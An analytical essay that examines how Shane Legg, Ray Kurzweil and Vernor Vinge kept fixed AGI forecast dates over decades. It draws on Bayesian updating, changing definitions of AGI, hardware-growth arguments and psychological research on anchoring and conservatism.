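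After 2023 the position is reversed, and Legg needed favorable evidence to stay at 50%. By September 2026, waiting alone would have lowered his probability to 28%, which is odds of 0.39. To bring him back to even odds, the other evidence had to multiply his odds by 1/0.39, or about 2.6. This is moderately strong evidence, about enough to move someone from 50% to 72%.

If Legg had updated only on the passage of time, his median would have moved from late 2026 to early 2029 by October 2023, and to the middle of 2031 by late November 2026. A forecaster with this curve who ignored all the news would therefore have moved the date later by 2026, so keeping the date fixed doesn't mean ignoring evidence, as critics tend to assume.

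Legg's revision of 25 November required stronger evidence than the one ten weeks earlier. If "before 2028" is meant literally, the passage of time alone left only a 14% chance of AGI in the remaining thirteen months, and raising that to 65% takes a likelihood ratio of about 11. The earlier revision took a ratio of 2.6, so the evidence Legg took in between the two statements had a likelihood ratio of about four. If he meant the end of 2028, it was about two. Either way, he revised his belief a long way in a short time, and most of that change was not visible in the headline year.

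### How far the result depends on the curve

The fitted log-normal curve doesn't match everything Legg said in 2009. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* he gave a 90% region of 2018 to 2036. Cutting 5% off each end of the curve gives roughly mid-2019 to early 2040, which is later at both ends. The narrowest range that holds 90% of the curve, 2018 to about mid-2037, is a better match. Legg probably meant something of that sort by a "region", but this range still ends about a year later than his. He may have drawn his 2009 curve by hand and only later noticed that it looked log-normal.

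The mismatch has little effect on the argument. Deleting everything after 2036 raises the corrected figure for September 2026 only from 28% to 34%, and Legg would still have needed a likelihood ratio of nearly 2 to get back to 50%. Placing the mode and mean in the middle of their years instead of at the beginning changes the figures by a few points at most.

A different set of Legg's numbers has a much larger effect. In 2011 an interviewer collecting experts' views on AI risk asked him for the years by which he gave human-level machine intelligence a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. He answered 2018, 2028 and 2050. A log-normal curve with a σ of about 0.67, nearly twice the 2009 value, fits these answers quite well.

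On the wider 2011 curve, updating only on the fact that AGI has not arrived gives a 29% chance of AGI by the end of 2028 as of October 2023, 15% as of September 2026, and a 7% chance before 2028 as of late November 2026. The likelihood ratios that Legg needed are then about 2.4, 6 and 24. Whether his 2023 statement required any favorable evidence therefore depends on which of his two earlier forecasts we treat as his real one. About half of the difference in 2023 arises because the 2009 curve puts 63% of its probability by 2028, compared with 50% for the 2011 curve. The other half arises because the 2011 curve has more of its probability in the distant future, where waiting does not reduce it.

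For the later statements, both sets of numbers show that Legg's old forecast alone could not have put him at 50% by September 2026. Either he had taken in a good deal of encouraging evidence, or he was repeating a number without correcting it for the time that had passed.

### What the number 2028 stood for

Press accounts make Legg's record look more uniform than it was. According to Fortune (2025), he had said for decades that his "median forecast" was 2028. But 2028 was the mean of his 2009 curve and became his median only in 2011.

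Legg has described the record in much the same way himself. At the end of Google DeepMind's podcast episode *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), Hannah Fry congratulated him on more than a decade of consistency and asked whether he was still at 50-50 by 2028. He said yes, and that people could find this on his blog from 2009. The blog gives the year but not the 50%. The difference isn't large, and it is hard to believe that he was hiding anything, since his account makes the old forecast look less optimistic than it was. But it shows how a forecaster can sincerely report an unchanged forecast after the meaning of the year has changed.

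The spread changed too, and by more. The table sets the percentiles of the 2009 curve beside the answers Legg gave in 2011.

| Chance of arrival by then | 2009 curve | 2011 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2020 | 2018 |
| 50% | Late 2026 | 2028 |
| 90% | 2036 | 2050 |

The middle of Legg's forecast moved by a year or two, and the late end moved by fourteen years, from 2036 to 2050. These two dates are comparable even though Legg gave 2036 as the top of a 90% region and 2050 as a 90th percentile, because the 90th percentile of the 2009 curve also falls in 2036.

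Carl Shulman had argued for this widening under the 2009 post, though we can't tell whether he persuaded Legg. The question itself may also have led to the wider forecast, since people asked directly for a 90% year may think harder about delays than people summarizing a curve they have already drawn. At the end of 2011 Legg left his mode and mean unchanged, yet his three percentiles from the same year fit a curve with a mode of about 2023 and a mean of about 2033. The unchanged figures and the percentiles can't both describe one log-normal belief. Most likely, he had a firm sense of the middle of his forecast and a much vaguer one of its tail, which has a large influence on the mean.

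Legg's later statements give less information about spread. In 2023 he told Patel that he wouldn't be surprised if AGI had not come by 2028, because research often runs into unexpected problems. That is consistent with a 50% forecast. In December 2025 he told Fry that minimal AGI could be one year away or five, and that his guess was about two. If five years was roughly his outer limit, his forecast had become much more concentrated, since the 2009 curve, corrected for time, gives only a 52% chance of AGI within five years of that conversation. An offhand "could be" is not a credible interval, so this is weak evidence, but it agrees with the likelihood ratios. Both suggest that between 2023 and 2025 his belief moved towards earlier arrival while his forecast date stayed at 2028.

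Legg's 2011 forecasts, like Vinge's, were conditional on no catastrophe intervening. Such a condition makes a date easier to keep, because a forecaster can blame a delay on the excluded event. But it matters less as the deadline approaches. In 2011 the assumption covered seventeen years in which something might go wrong, and by 2026 it covered two.

### What counted as AGI

In the same podcast Legg said that when people tell him AGI is three years away, or fifteen or twenty, he often finds that they mean different things by the term. Sometimes he and they agree about what will happen and disagree only about what to call it. One person can also mean different things by the term at different times. A forecaster who keeps the same year but makes the definition easier to meet has become more pessimistic about the original event, or more optimistic if he makes it harder.

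#### Legg

In 2009 Legg predicted "roughly human level AGI" and gave no test for it, partly because of the term's origin. He told Fry that he had suggested "artificial general intelligence" as the name for a field of study, but people soon began asking when they would have an AGI, as though it were an object. The term then needed a definition, which he thought he should perhaps have supplied. In 2011 he called "human level" vague, since a machine would be better than people at some things and worse at others.

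Legg did have a precise theory of intelligence by then. In his 2008 doctoral thesis, he scored a machine on how well it performs across every environment that a computer could simulate, with simpler environments counting for more. But how simple an environment is depends on the computer used to describe it, and the theory doesn't specify which computer to use. He told Patel that he came to think the natural way to settle this was to use humans, in the kind of world they live in, as the reference point. This led him to the standard he now calls minimal AGI.

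That bar has been steady since at least 2023. Legg gave Patel a two-part test for it and gave Fry almost the same one two years later. First, the machine has to match typical human performance on a large collection of tasks. Then a team of people, who can look inside the system, spends a month or more searching for a cognitive task that people can typically do and the machine can't. If they find one, the machine is not an AGI. Only the label was new, and he needed it to distinguish this bar from full AGI.

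So if the bar moved, it moved between 2009 and 2023, and what that implies depends on how we read "roughly human level".

If Legg meant the abilities of an ordinary person, minimal AGI is the same event under a new name, and the likelihood ratios above do not change. This is the most natural interpretation, and evidently Legg's own, since he referred Fry to the 2009 post.

Suppose instead that he meant the whole range of human ability. Then minimal AGI is a lower bar, and the forecast to compare with 2009 is the one for full AGI, which in December 2025 Legg expected three to six years after minimal AGI. Adding that to 2028 gives 2031 to 2034. By December 2025, the fact that AGI had not yet arrived would by itself have moved the median of the 2009 curve to the autumn of 2030. On this reading, Legg's forecast for the original event had slipped slightly more than the passage of time required,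 and the good news in the table came only from an easier definition.

The definition may also have become stricter, since "roughly" human level allows gaps in ability that the test for minimal AGI does not. In December 2025 Legg said that AI systems still could not learn new skills over a long period, as a person does in a new job. They also had trouble judging which of two cars was bigger when one was further away, and counting the lines that met at a point in a diagram. In 2009 plenty of people would have said that a machine that spoke 150 languages and wrote working software was roughly at human level, even if it had trouble with diagrams. If Legg would have agreed, keeping 2028 under the stricter test took more good news than the table shows.

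Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, reports that the institute's opening essay, by Legg, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, defined AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. That definition is much closer to full AGI, yet in the same week of September 2026 Legg repeated his 50% forecast for minimal AGI. Anyone who applied the institute's definition to that forecast would think it far bolder than it was. Legg did not, however, loosen his definition when others were announcing that AGI had arrived. 凤凰网 reports his view that GPT-6 Astra fell short even of OpenAI's own standard, the ability to do most economically valuable cognitive work.

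#### Kurzweil

Kurzweil has raised his standard, at least as he describes it. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ray Kurzweil*, an interview from about 2022, he said that computers would pass the Turing test in 2029 and that he hadn't changed his prediction at all. By Kurzweil's account, Alan Turing had suggested that a conversation of about fifteen minutes would be enough. Kurzweil wanted several hours with a judge who knew what computers could and couldn't do, and he allowed that it might take days or weeks to be convincing.

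About three years later, according to TWiT's *Beyond AGI*, he still expected AGI by 2029 and defined it as matching experts in every field at the same time. No human can do that. A machine that could would have to hide most of its knowledge to pass a Turing test, because a judge would quickly notice that it knew too much.

This seems to make him more optimistic than he was. If he expects a machine with every kind of expertise by 2029, he should expect one that can pass for an ordinary person some time before then. That agrees with what he told Science Friday in 2024, that AGI would probably come sooner than his date.

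But a rising standard also keeps the date from looking too late. In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, Kurzweil said that language models had already convinced some people, though not him, and that he expected acceptance to spread gradually. If machines meet the original standard several years before 2029, then under strict scoring the 1999 forecast was too late. Under the newer definition, the event is still in the future and 2029 still looks about right. Nothing in either interview suggests that he raised the standard for this reason.

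#### Vinge

From the beginning, Vinge was predicting a different event from Legg's, the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence by any of four routes. His date is harder to meet than Legg's because a machine that only just passed the test for minimal AGI in 2030 would not count, but it is easier in that an enhanced human would count, even without AGI.

Having several routes also lets a forecaster keep the same date while changing their mind about every route. Suppose someone in 1993 thinks that each of four independent routes has a 30% chance of producing superhuman intelligence by 2030. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. By 2020 this person gives three of the routes only 2% each, but gives the fourth, AI, 75%. The overall chance is 1 − 0.25 × 0.98³, which is still 76%. These numbers are invented to illustrate the point, and Vinge published nothing like them.

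### Whether this reading can excuse any date

An obvious objection is that, with a little freedom in what we assume about the spread, the definition and the news, we could make any unchanged date look like the work of an attentive forecaster. If someone says 2029 every year for thirty years, we can always suppose that their probability rose and fell in private. Because this explanation would fit any such record, the fit gives us no reason to believe it of a particular forecaster.

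The objection succeeds in Vinge's case. We can try to adjust his window for the time that has passed, but only with made-up probabilities. Suppose "surprised" meant that he gave 5% to arrival before 2005 and 5% to arrival after 2030, with the other 90% spread evenly over the years between. By August 2011, when he repeated the forecast, AGI had not arrived, but the chance of arrival after 2030 would have risen only to 7%, so his surprise would still have been reasonable. By the start of 2024, the year he died, that chance would have been 17%.

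If he would have used the same word for something with a 20% chance, and the extra probability is taken from the years in the window, then the chance of arrival after 2030 is 26% in August 2011 and 50% at the start of 2024. At 50%, nobody should be surprised. Both versions fit what he wrote, so whether he could rationally have kept his forecast to the end depends on what probability he meant by the word, which he never gave.

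We know even less about Kurzweil's beliefs, because "by 2029" leaves open how much earlier AGI might have come. If he had put nearly all of his probability on 2028 and 2029, he would have learned nothing from the wait so far. If he thought, as he now says, that 2029 was conservative, he must have given earlier years a fair chance, and each of them that passed without AGI should have lowered his confidence unless good news made up for it. He may have made that correction, but his statements don't show whether he did.

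Legg's case is different because his later forecast could have been inconsistent with his earlier one. If he had said 90% in October 2023, moving there from his 2009 curve would have required evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 9, and we could ask what that evidence was. His actual figure was within a point or two of what the 2009 curve implied after updating for the time that had passed without AGI. This modestly supports the view that his belief changed while his year stayed the same. The support is only modest because his 2011 answers give 29% for the same date.

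The three statements of 50% between October 2023 and September 2026 are harder to credit. Over that period, waiting alone lowered the corrected figure from 49% to 28%, so evidence of progress had to roughly offset that fall. If "50%" covers anything from 45% to 55%, the ratio Legg needed by September 2026 could have been anywhere between about 2.1 and 3.1, and AI did advance quickly in those years. But someone who had got used to saying "50% by 2028" would have made the same three statements, and we can't tell from the calculation which happened. The figure of 65% in November is more informative, since habit would have given 50% again.

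## The view that the evidence was what the forecasters expected

A forecaster may also keep a date because nothing has happened to contradict the reasoning behind it. Vinge, Kurzweil and Legg all relied on the growth of computing power, which had been under way for decades when they made their forecasts and didn't depend on how AI research was going. On this view, a chess victory or a bankrupt AI company is hardly evidence about when AGI will arrive, much as a cold week in April is hardly evidence about the date of midsummer. The forecaster would instead watch the price of computing and keep the date as long as it falls on schedule.

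Kurzweil has argued this most directly. In a talk in Barcelona in March 2025, he said that the computation a dollar buys had grown exponentially since 1939 despite wars and economic shifts, and that he had used this data in 1999 to predict human-level AI by 2029. He put the growth at 75 quadrillion-fold, which is about 56 doublings in 86 years, or roughly one every year and a half.

One reason to expect such a trend to survive an AI winter is that most of the money behind it came from outside AI. Game players, banks and weather services wanted faster chips, and manufacturers kept improving them after funding for AI collapsed in the late 1980s. Vinge argued that every advance in automation brought such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage that a law against it would only ensure that someone else got it first. If so, a few years of disappointing results in AI laboratories probably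 wouldn't stop the technology either.

### Kurzweil: the price of computing, the brain and the software

Kurzweil needed to know how fast computing was getting cheaper, how much of it a brain does, and how long the software would take. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, took 49 calculating machines and computers from across the twentieth century and plotted how many calculations per second 1,000 dollars bought, after inflation. On a graph where steady exponential growth makes a straight line, his points curved upwards. The doubling time had been three years between 1910 and 1950 and two years between 1950 and 1966, and by 2001 it was about one year. He fitted this curve:

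calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^(t/100) − 11)

Here t is the number of years since 1900. For 2000 the exponent is 9.4, which means about 2.5 billion calculations per second.

For the brain, he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second in each connection:

10¹¹ × 10³ × 200 = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second

This is about 8 million times what 1,000 dollars bought in 2000, or 23 doublings. At one doubling a year, a 1,000-dollar computer matches a brain in 2023, the same year the fitted curve gives. Elsewhere in the essay, Kurzweil predicted that personal computers would match a brain around 2020, and he expected supercomputers to do so by 2010.

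He also expected the best-known part of the trend, Moore's law, to end by 2019. The number of transistors on a chip would stop doubling regularly because the transistors would be only a few atoms wide. But integrated circuits were the fifth technology on his graph, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors. Each time one technology had reached its limits, another had replaced it, and he thought three-dimensional circuits would be next. So the end of Moore's law gave him no reason to change the date. This also made his forecast harder to test, since he could interpret a slowdown as the usual pause between two technologies, and only a long slowdown would count against him.

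Kurzweil always thought AGI would need software as well as powerful hardware. In Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), he expected a 1,000-dollar computer to match the brain by around 2020 and researchers to have largely mastered the software of intelligence by 2029, which allowed about nine more years for the software. His preferred method was to scan the brain in fine detail, work out how each region processes information, and rebuild those methods in a computer. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Human' machines*, a review of his 1999 book, lists his prediction that scanning a whole brain would be possible by 2020 to 2025. The scanner and the computer would therefore both be ready in the early 2020s, a few years before AGI.

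Kurzweil's allowance for software development was flexible. He gave 2029 whether cheap brain-scale hardware came in 2020, leaving researchers nine years, or in 2023, leaving them six. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his 2005 book, he halved his estimate of the brain's computing capacity to 10¹⁶ calculations per second but still expected a 1,000-dollar computer to reach it around 2023. Halving the estimate should bring the date forward by only about a year, so rounding could hide the difference. Rounding is a weaker explanation for why 2029 stayed fixed when the hardware date moved by three years, which suggests that 2029 didn't follow very strictly from the calculation.

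### Vinge: hardware and several routes

Vinge published no formula, but in 1993 he wrote that his forecast rested largely on the "amazingly steady curve" of computer hardware, for which he cited Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. Moravec based his estimate of the brain's power on the retina because he knew from robotics how much computing it takes to process images. In a 1997 version, he estimated that a computer needs about a billion instructions per second to do the retina's work. The brain is about 75,000 times heavier than the tissue that does that work, so he put the whole brain at about 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

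Vinge expected the software to take longer than the hardware. He thought it would involve false starts and a lot of experimentation, so self-aware machines would probably arrive only after computers had become substantially more powerful than the brain. This is hard to reconcile with his window, because anyone who accepted the 1992 workshop's range of 2002 to 2032 for brain-scale hardware and then added time for software should have given a fair chance to dates after 2030, unless another route to superhuman intelligence turned out to be quicker.

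The second part of Vinge's case is that several kinds of projects might lead to the Singularity. In 2010 he called their breadth one of the strongest arguments for it, and counted hundreds of thousands of serious researchers, many of whom didn't know they were taking part. Since 1993 he had dropped biology from his list and added Digital Gaia, his name for networks of small sensors and processors embedded in everyday objects. With several fields advancing at once, a winter in one of them matters less.

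But by his own account, three of the four routes in the 1993 paper depended largely on better hardware, so those three could fail together. In the earlier example, four independent routes with a 30% chance each gave a 76% chance that at least one would succeed. If three of them need hardware to keep improving, and there is an even chance that it will, the total falls to 63%, even though each route still has a 30% chance on its own.

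Vinge wrote in 1993 that a levelling off in hardware progress in the early 2000s would count against his forecast. In 2010 he noted that supercomputers had reached petaflops, or 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per second, and still seemed to be on track with Moravec's projection, so his forecast passed that test.

### Legg: supercomputers, machine learning and neuroscience

Legg began *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* with a graph of the speed of the world's fastest computers over fifty years, measured by how quickly they solve large systems of linear equations. People had told him in 1990, and others in 2000, that the growth couldn't last another decade, and he reported that they had been wrong. He expected about 10¹⁸ operations per second by 2020 and 10²⁰ before 2030, even if growth slowed a little.

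Legg concluded that computing power was unlikely to hold AGI back and turned to the algorithms, where neuroscience encouraged him. Researchers had found that the brain learns from rewards partly by temporal difference learning, a method also used in computer science, in which a learner corrects each prediction using the next one. Leading experts told him that they already had a pretty good idea of how this part of the brain works and would understand it within ten years. Legg thought such findings would help even if nobody copied the brain, because each one ruled out many designs that AGI researchers might otherwise try.

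The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, was harder. Legg doubted that neuroscientists studying it would help much with AGI for at least five years. He guessed that machine learning would instead produce something to fill the same role within ten years, by about 2019. Adding a few years to put the parts together gives a date of about 2025.

Legg didn't do that last calculation in the post, and he could not have got the year from this argument, because he had already been predicting 2025 for ten years and, by his own account, had encountered far more neuroscience in 2009 than ever before. The post is better read as a check of his existing date against what he had learned since.

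### Whether hardware can date the algorithms

All three arguments are open to the same objection. A computer as powerful as a brain is not intelligent until someone writes the right program for it, and a graph of computing power doesn't show when that will happen. Legg wrote in 2009 that the main question was whether researchers could find the right algorithms.

Legg expected a 20-petaflop supercomputer in about 2011. It would perform 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, the same as Kurzweil's 2001 estimate for the brain. (Their units differ slightly, but not enough to matter for estimates this rough.) If that estimate was right, the hardware would be ready fourteen years before Legg's most likely year for AGI. Kurzweil expected supercomputers to match the brain nineteen years before his own date. In both forecasts, the hardware trend reaches the brain's estimated capacity around 2010, and the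 remaining years are an allowance for software.

Kurzweil knew that software was the weaker half of his case. In *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002), he observed that far fewer people now doubted the hardware and that the dispute had moved to software, and in Edge's *The Singularity* he called the software question "more controversial". He answered that software was improving exponentially too, and in *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?* he gave O'Keefe (2013) this reason for having consistently said 2029. But in a reply to critics quoted in *Responses to contrarianism in AI (luddites, pessimists, and victims of negativity bias)*, he also accepted that software takes longer to double than hardware. If AGI needs both, its arrival date therefore depends on software, the slower of the two.

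In his 2005 book, Kurzweil pointed out that the resolution of brain scanners was doubling every year, that databases of brain scans were growing about as fast, and that working models of brain regions followed soon after the data. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, AI Impacts' reconstruction of the book's argument, says he had not compared this progress with hardware or measured it in years, so it was unclear whether the software would be ready in time. To get a date from a growth rate, we also need to know where the growth starts and how far it has to go. Kurzweil had estimates of both for hardware (2.5 billion calculations per second in 2000, and 2 × 10¹⁶ for a brain), but only the growth rate for understanding the brain.

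Legg gave a better reply in his 2009 post. He argued that computing power would still matter even if it was no longer the obstacle, because it helps researchers search for algorithms and lets them use less efficient ones. A researcher who can run an experiment in an hour can test many more ideas than one who has to wait a month. A program that wastes most of its computation may still work if enough computing power is available.

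By a rough calculation, an algorithm that learns far less efficiently than a child might still be affordable. Suppose a person needs twenty years to learn what an adult knows, and the brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second throughout, or about 1.3 × 10²⁵ in total. Eighty computers, each as fast as a brain, could do this in three months if they could share the work. If their algorithm needed 1,000 times as much computation as a child does, 80,000 computers could finish in the same time. At Kurzweil's price of 1,000 dollars each, they would cost 80 million dollars. A large company could pay that, or it could wait for computing power per dollar to double ten times, which would cut the price to about 80,000 dollars.

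The later success of scaling, which means training larger neural networks on more data with more computing power, supports Legg's reply quite well. The network that won the image-recognition contest in 2012 relied mostly on ideas from the 1980s and ran on two gaming graphics cards. In 2009, Legg had pointed out that a PC with two high-end cards could perform about 10¹³ operations per second, and that such cards had made one kind of neural network train about a hundred times faster. Today's language models fit the point about efficiency even better. They learn from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, but are still useful because companies can afford the computation.

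Algorithms still had to improve, and nobody knows how long researchers would have taken to invent the transformer on slower machines. Scaling is therefore good evidence that AI progress depends heavily on computing power, but much weaker evidence that AGI will arrive in any particular year. In 2009 nobody knew how inefficient the first successful algorithms would be, so Legg's argument was as compatible with AGI in 2040 as in 2025.

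Scaling also weakens the claim that the mood of the field doesn't matter. Since about 2010, the computation used to train the largest models has grown much faster than falling prices alone would allow, because companies have spent far more on it. They spent more because AI was going well. A forecaster who had counted only on falling prices should have moved the date earlier when spending rose.

### What an error in the brain estimate costs

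Another objection is that nobody knows how much computation a brain does. Kurzweil's reply was that, with exponential growth, even large errors move the date by relatively few years. If the true requirement is some factor higher than the estimate, the delay is

delay = doubling time × log₂(factor)

If the estimate is 100 times too low, reaching the true requirement takes log₂(100), or about 6.64, more doublings. With a doubling time of eighteen months, close to the long-run average that Kurzweil's Barcelona figures imply, the delay is 1.5 × 6.64, or about ten years. If the estimate is 100 times too high, the date comes about ten years earlier. The table gives the shift for other errors and doubling times.

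| Error in the estimate | Doubling every year | Doubling every 18 months | Doubling every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 100 | 7 years | 10 years | 13 years |
| Factor of 1,000 | 10 years | 15 years | 20 years |
| Factor of a million | 20 years | 30 years | 40 years |

In 2001 Kurzweil estimated that a 100-fold increase in computing power would take about six years, and he expected that time to shrink because the doubling time was getting shorter. Legg's figures for supercomputers imply about ten years, since he expected them to reach 10¹⁸ operations per second by 2020 and 10²⁰ before 2030.

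An error of ten years mattered little in Kurzweil's argument with experts who expected AGI in about a hundred years, but it is large for someone who names a single year. An uncertainty of a factor of 100 in either direction covers twenty years, which is more than Legg's 90% range from 2018 to 2036. Legg could reply that he no longer thought computing power was the obstacle, but then he couldn't use the hardware trend to justify such a narrow range.

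The real disagreement was much wider than a factor of 100. According to Vinge, one minority at the 1992 workshop thought the largest computers were within three orders of magnitude (a factor of 1,000) of the brain. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believed, which could make the gap as large as ten orders of magnitude. These two figures are seven orders of magnitude apart, or about 23 doublings. At eighteen months per doubling, closing that difference would take about 35 years, which is ten years longer than Vinge's entire window.

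Dettmers (2015) made a similar case for a higher estimate of the brain's computing power. He compared a single neuron with a convolutional network, a type of neural network often used to recognize images, and found that they process information in very similar ways. From this, he estimated the brain's total computing power and concluded that a technological singularity was unlikely this century. A higher estimate alone could hardly justify that conclusion. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, the estimate would have to be about 10¹⁴ times higher to move the forecast date for AGI from 2029 to 2100. Dettmers also drew on his knowledge of high-performance computing, and his conclusion makes most sense if he expected its growth to slow.

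A slowdown is the more serious risk to Kurzweil's date. His 23 doublings from 2000 end in 2023 if each takes a year, in 2034 if each takes eighteen months, and in 2046 if each takes two years. Any time needed for software would come after that. He could be right about the brain and still be decades off if the doubling time stopped shrinking.

### When a date of this kind is robust

A forecaster is justified in ignoring most AI news only if three conditions hold. Computing power has to grow on schedule regardless of how AI research is going. A shortage of computing power has to be what is delaying AGI, because if researchers already have enough and are waiting for an idea, the price of computing doesn't help predict when they will have it. Finally, the forecaster's uncertainty about how much computing AGI needs, converted into years, has to be small compared with the range of dates in the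 forecast. Vinge's 25-year window comes closer to meeting this last condition than Kurzweil's single year, but the disagreement at the workshop was too wide even for Vinge's window.

The forecaster must also be prepared to move the date if the trend breaks. Vinge said in advance what a break would look like, and Legg gave speeds for 2020 and 2030 that could be checked. Kurzweil's curve was also precise enough to check, but because he expected pauses between technologies, it was unclear how long a slowdown would have to last before he gave up the 2029 date.

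Even when a date meets these conditions, AI news is uninformative only while computers are too weak. Vinge thought it probably foolish to expect human-level AI before hardware matched the brain, so the failures of the 1990s were about as likely whether AGI was coming in 2029 or in 2100. Once researchers have enough computing power, programs should soon start to show general abilities if AGI is close. If they don't, the algorithms are probably harder to find than the forecaster thought. On Kurzweil's and Legg's figures, the largest machines had enough computing power around 2010, although Kurzweil could move this to the early 2020s by counting from a $1,000 computer. After that, neither could blame failures in AI research on weak hardware, and the successes of deep learning were also evidence about their dates.

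## The view that the forecasters were anchored

Kurzweil kept his 2029 forecast when his hardware date moved by three years, and Legg's new argument in 2009 led to the same year he was already forecasting. A critic could therefore suspect that each man chose his year first and found reasons for it later.

Psychologists use "anchoring" to mean staying too close to an initial number when new information should change it. Someone who stays near a good first estimate because little has happened to change it is not anchored. The case against the three forecasters is that people generally move too little from a first number and have more reason to stay near it once it is public and part of their reputation.

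### First numbers and small adjustments

Tversky and Kahneman described the best-known demonstration of anchoring in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects to get a number between 0 and 100. The subjects said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% in the group that got 10 and 45% in the group that got 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

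Another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments is closer to the AGI forecasts than the wheel experiment, because the forecasters didn't get 2029 from a random number. High-school students had five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and the other saw the same numbers in ascending order. The median estimate was 2,250 in the first group and 512 in the second, and the correct answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman thought the students multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted upwards, but not nearly far enough. The students had made their own anchors by doing part of the calculation. A forecaster who worked out a date in 1999 was in a similar position, with most of the relevant evidence still to come.

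Other experiments measured how far people revise a probability when the correct revision can be calculated. In a typical one, a bag is equally likely to contain 700 red and 300 blue chips or 300 red and 700 blue. Suppose someone draws twelve chips, putting each one back before the next draw, and gets eight reds and four blues. Each red multiplies the odds that the bag is mostly red by 7/3, and each blue divides them by 7/3. Starting from even odds, the result is (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, which is a probability of 97%.

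People rarely go that far. The psychologist Ward Edwards, who ran many such studies, called this conservatism. Edwards (1968) wrote in *Conservatism in human information processing* that, as a first approximation, it takes two to five observations to change people's opinions as much as one should. By that rule, someone who saw the twelve chips would be only 66% to 84% sure. Edwards thought the main cause was that people understand what each observation means but are bad at combining them. If so, the problem should be serious for a forecaster who has to combine thirty years of news.

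Conservatism alone doesn't explain a forecast that never moves, though. The forecaster in the earlier example starts at 50% and should reach 83% after twenty good years for the trend she relies on. If she needs two to five observations to update as much as she should from one, she reaches only 58% to 69%. That is much too low, but she has still moved. If she still says exactly 50%, something other than conservatism must be keeping her there.

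Conservatism also depends on how strong the evidence is. Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, found less conservatism when each observation was less informative. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, tested much weaker evidence and found that the error reversed. They showed 500 people a single card from one of two decks, told them how many spades and diamonds each deck held, and asked which deck the card came from. When the decks were very different, people reacted as if the card were about two-thirds as informative as it was. When the decks were almost the same, people treated it as more than twice as informative as it was. The error changed direction at a card that should move someone from 50% to 64%. Augenblick and colleagues propose that people know which way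 to move but are unsure how far, so they move by a middling amount however strong the evidence is.

One good year for the trend should move the forecaster only from 50% to 52%. Evidence that weak is well below the point at which people switch from overreacting to underreacting. On the curve that Augenblick and colleagues fitted to their data, she would treat it as about 1.6 times as informative as it is. After twenty such years, taken one at a time, she would be at 93%, which is too high. If she ignored the subject for twenty years and then weighed all the evidence at once, she would reach only 78%. Card experiments are very different from AI forecasting, but they suggest that a forecaster who reviews her date every year is more likely to overreact to ordinary news than to underreact.

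This assumes that she notices the news and knows whether it suggests an earlier or later date. Augenblick and colleagues expect people to react too little when the direction is unclear, as it often was with AI news. Deep Blue's victory could mean that machines were catching up with people, or that chess needs less general intelligence than people had thought. A forecaster who couldn't decide between these would probably have left her date unchanged.

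### Forecasters with a reputation to protect

Economic forecasters are a better comparison in one respect, because they publish their forecasts and revisions. The economist William Nordhaus studied repeated forecasts of one fixed event, such as output in a particular year. If each forecast uses all the information available, nobody should be able to predict the next revision from the last one. Suppose news arrives that should raise an inflation forecast from 2% to 4%. An efficient forecaster goes to 4% immediately, and her next revision may be up or down. A reluctant one goes to 3% this month and 3.5% the next, so anyone who saw the first revision could guess the direction of the second.

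Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, applied this test to forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices. Successive revisions were positively correlated in fifty of his fifty-one tests, meaning that each revision tended to go in the same direction as the one before. The forecasters took in news gradually when they should have used it at once.

*Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters*, a related study of about 1,200 revisions made between 1978 and 1982, suggests that reputation played a part, because forecasters seemed to dislike looking inconsistent. Making a large revision means admitting that last month's number was wrong, whereas several small ones look like fine-tuning. More recently, Fuhrer found in *Intrinsic Expectations Persistence* that both professional forecasters and households revised very gradually and drew heavily on the previous survey's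 typical answer, which pulled them towards the crowd. Kurzweil and Legg can't have been following the crowd in the 2000s, because their dates were far earlier than most experts', so any anchoring must have been to their own numbers.

Both forecasters had reasons to stick to their original dates. Kurzweil has a public bet on his, and interviewers regularly congratulate both on their consistency. Few people would remember a forecaster who had said 2029 in 1999, 2045 in 2008 and 2030 in 2023, even if each change was justified.

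Nordhaus's test can't show whether anchoring influenced the forecasters while their forecasts stayed constant, because it requires revisions. It does give a prediction for Legg, who has now made one clear revision, from 50% to 65% in November 2026. If he was anchored at 50% and had only begun to catch up with the evidence, his next revisions should tend to be upwards too. If 65% already reflected everything he knew, the direction of his next revision should be unpredictable.

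### Confirming a forecast and leaving it alone

The largest body of evidence on how good forecasters change their minds comes from a tournament that the US intelligence agencies' research arm ran between 2011 and 2015. Volunteers gave probabilities for geopolitical events, such as whether a head of state would leave office by a certain date, and could change them at any time. In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) analysed forecasts on 481 questions by 515 people who worked alone. To avoid circular results, they randomly split each person's questions into two halves and compared updating habits on one half with accuracy on the other.

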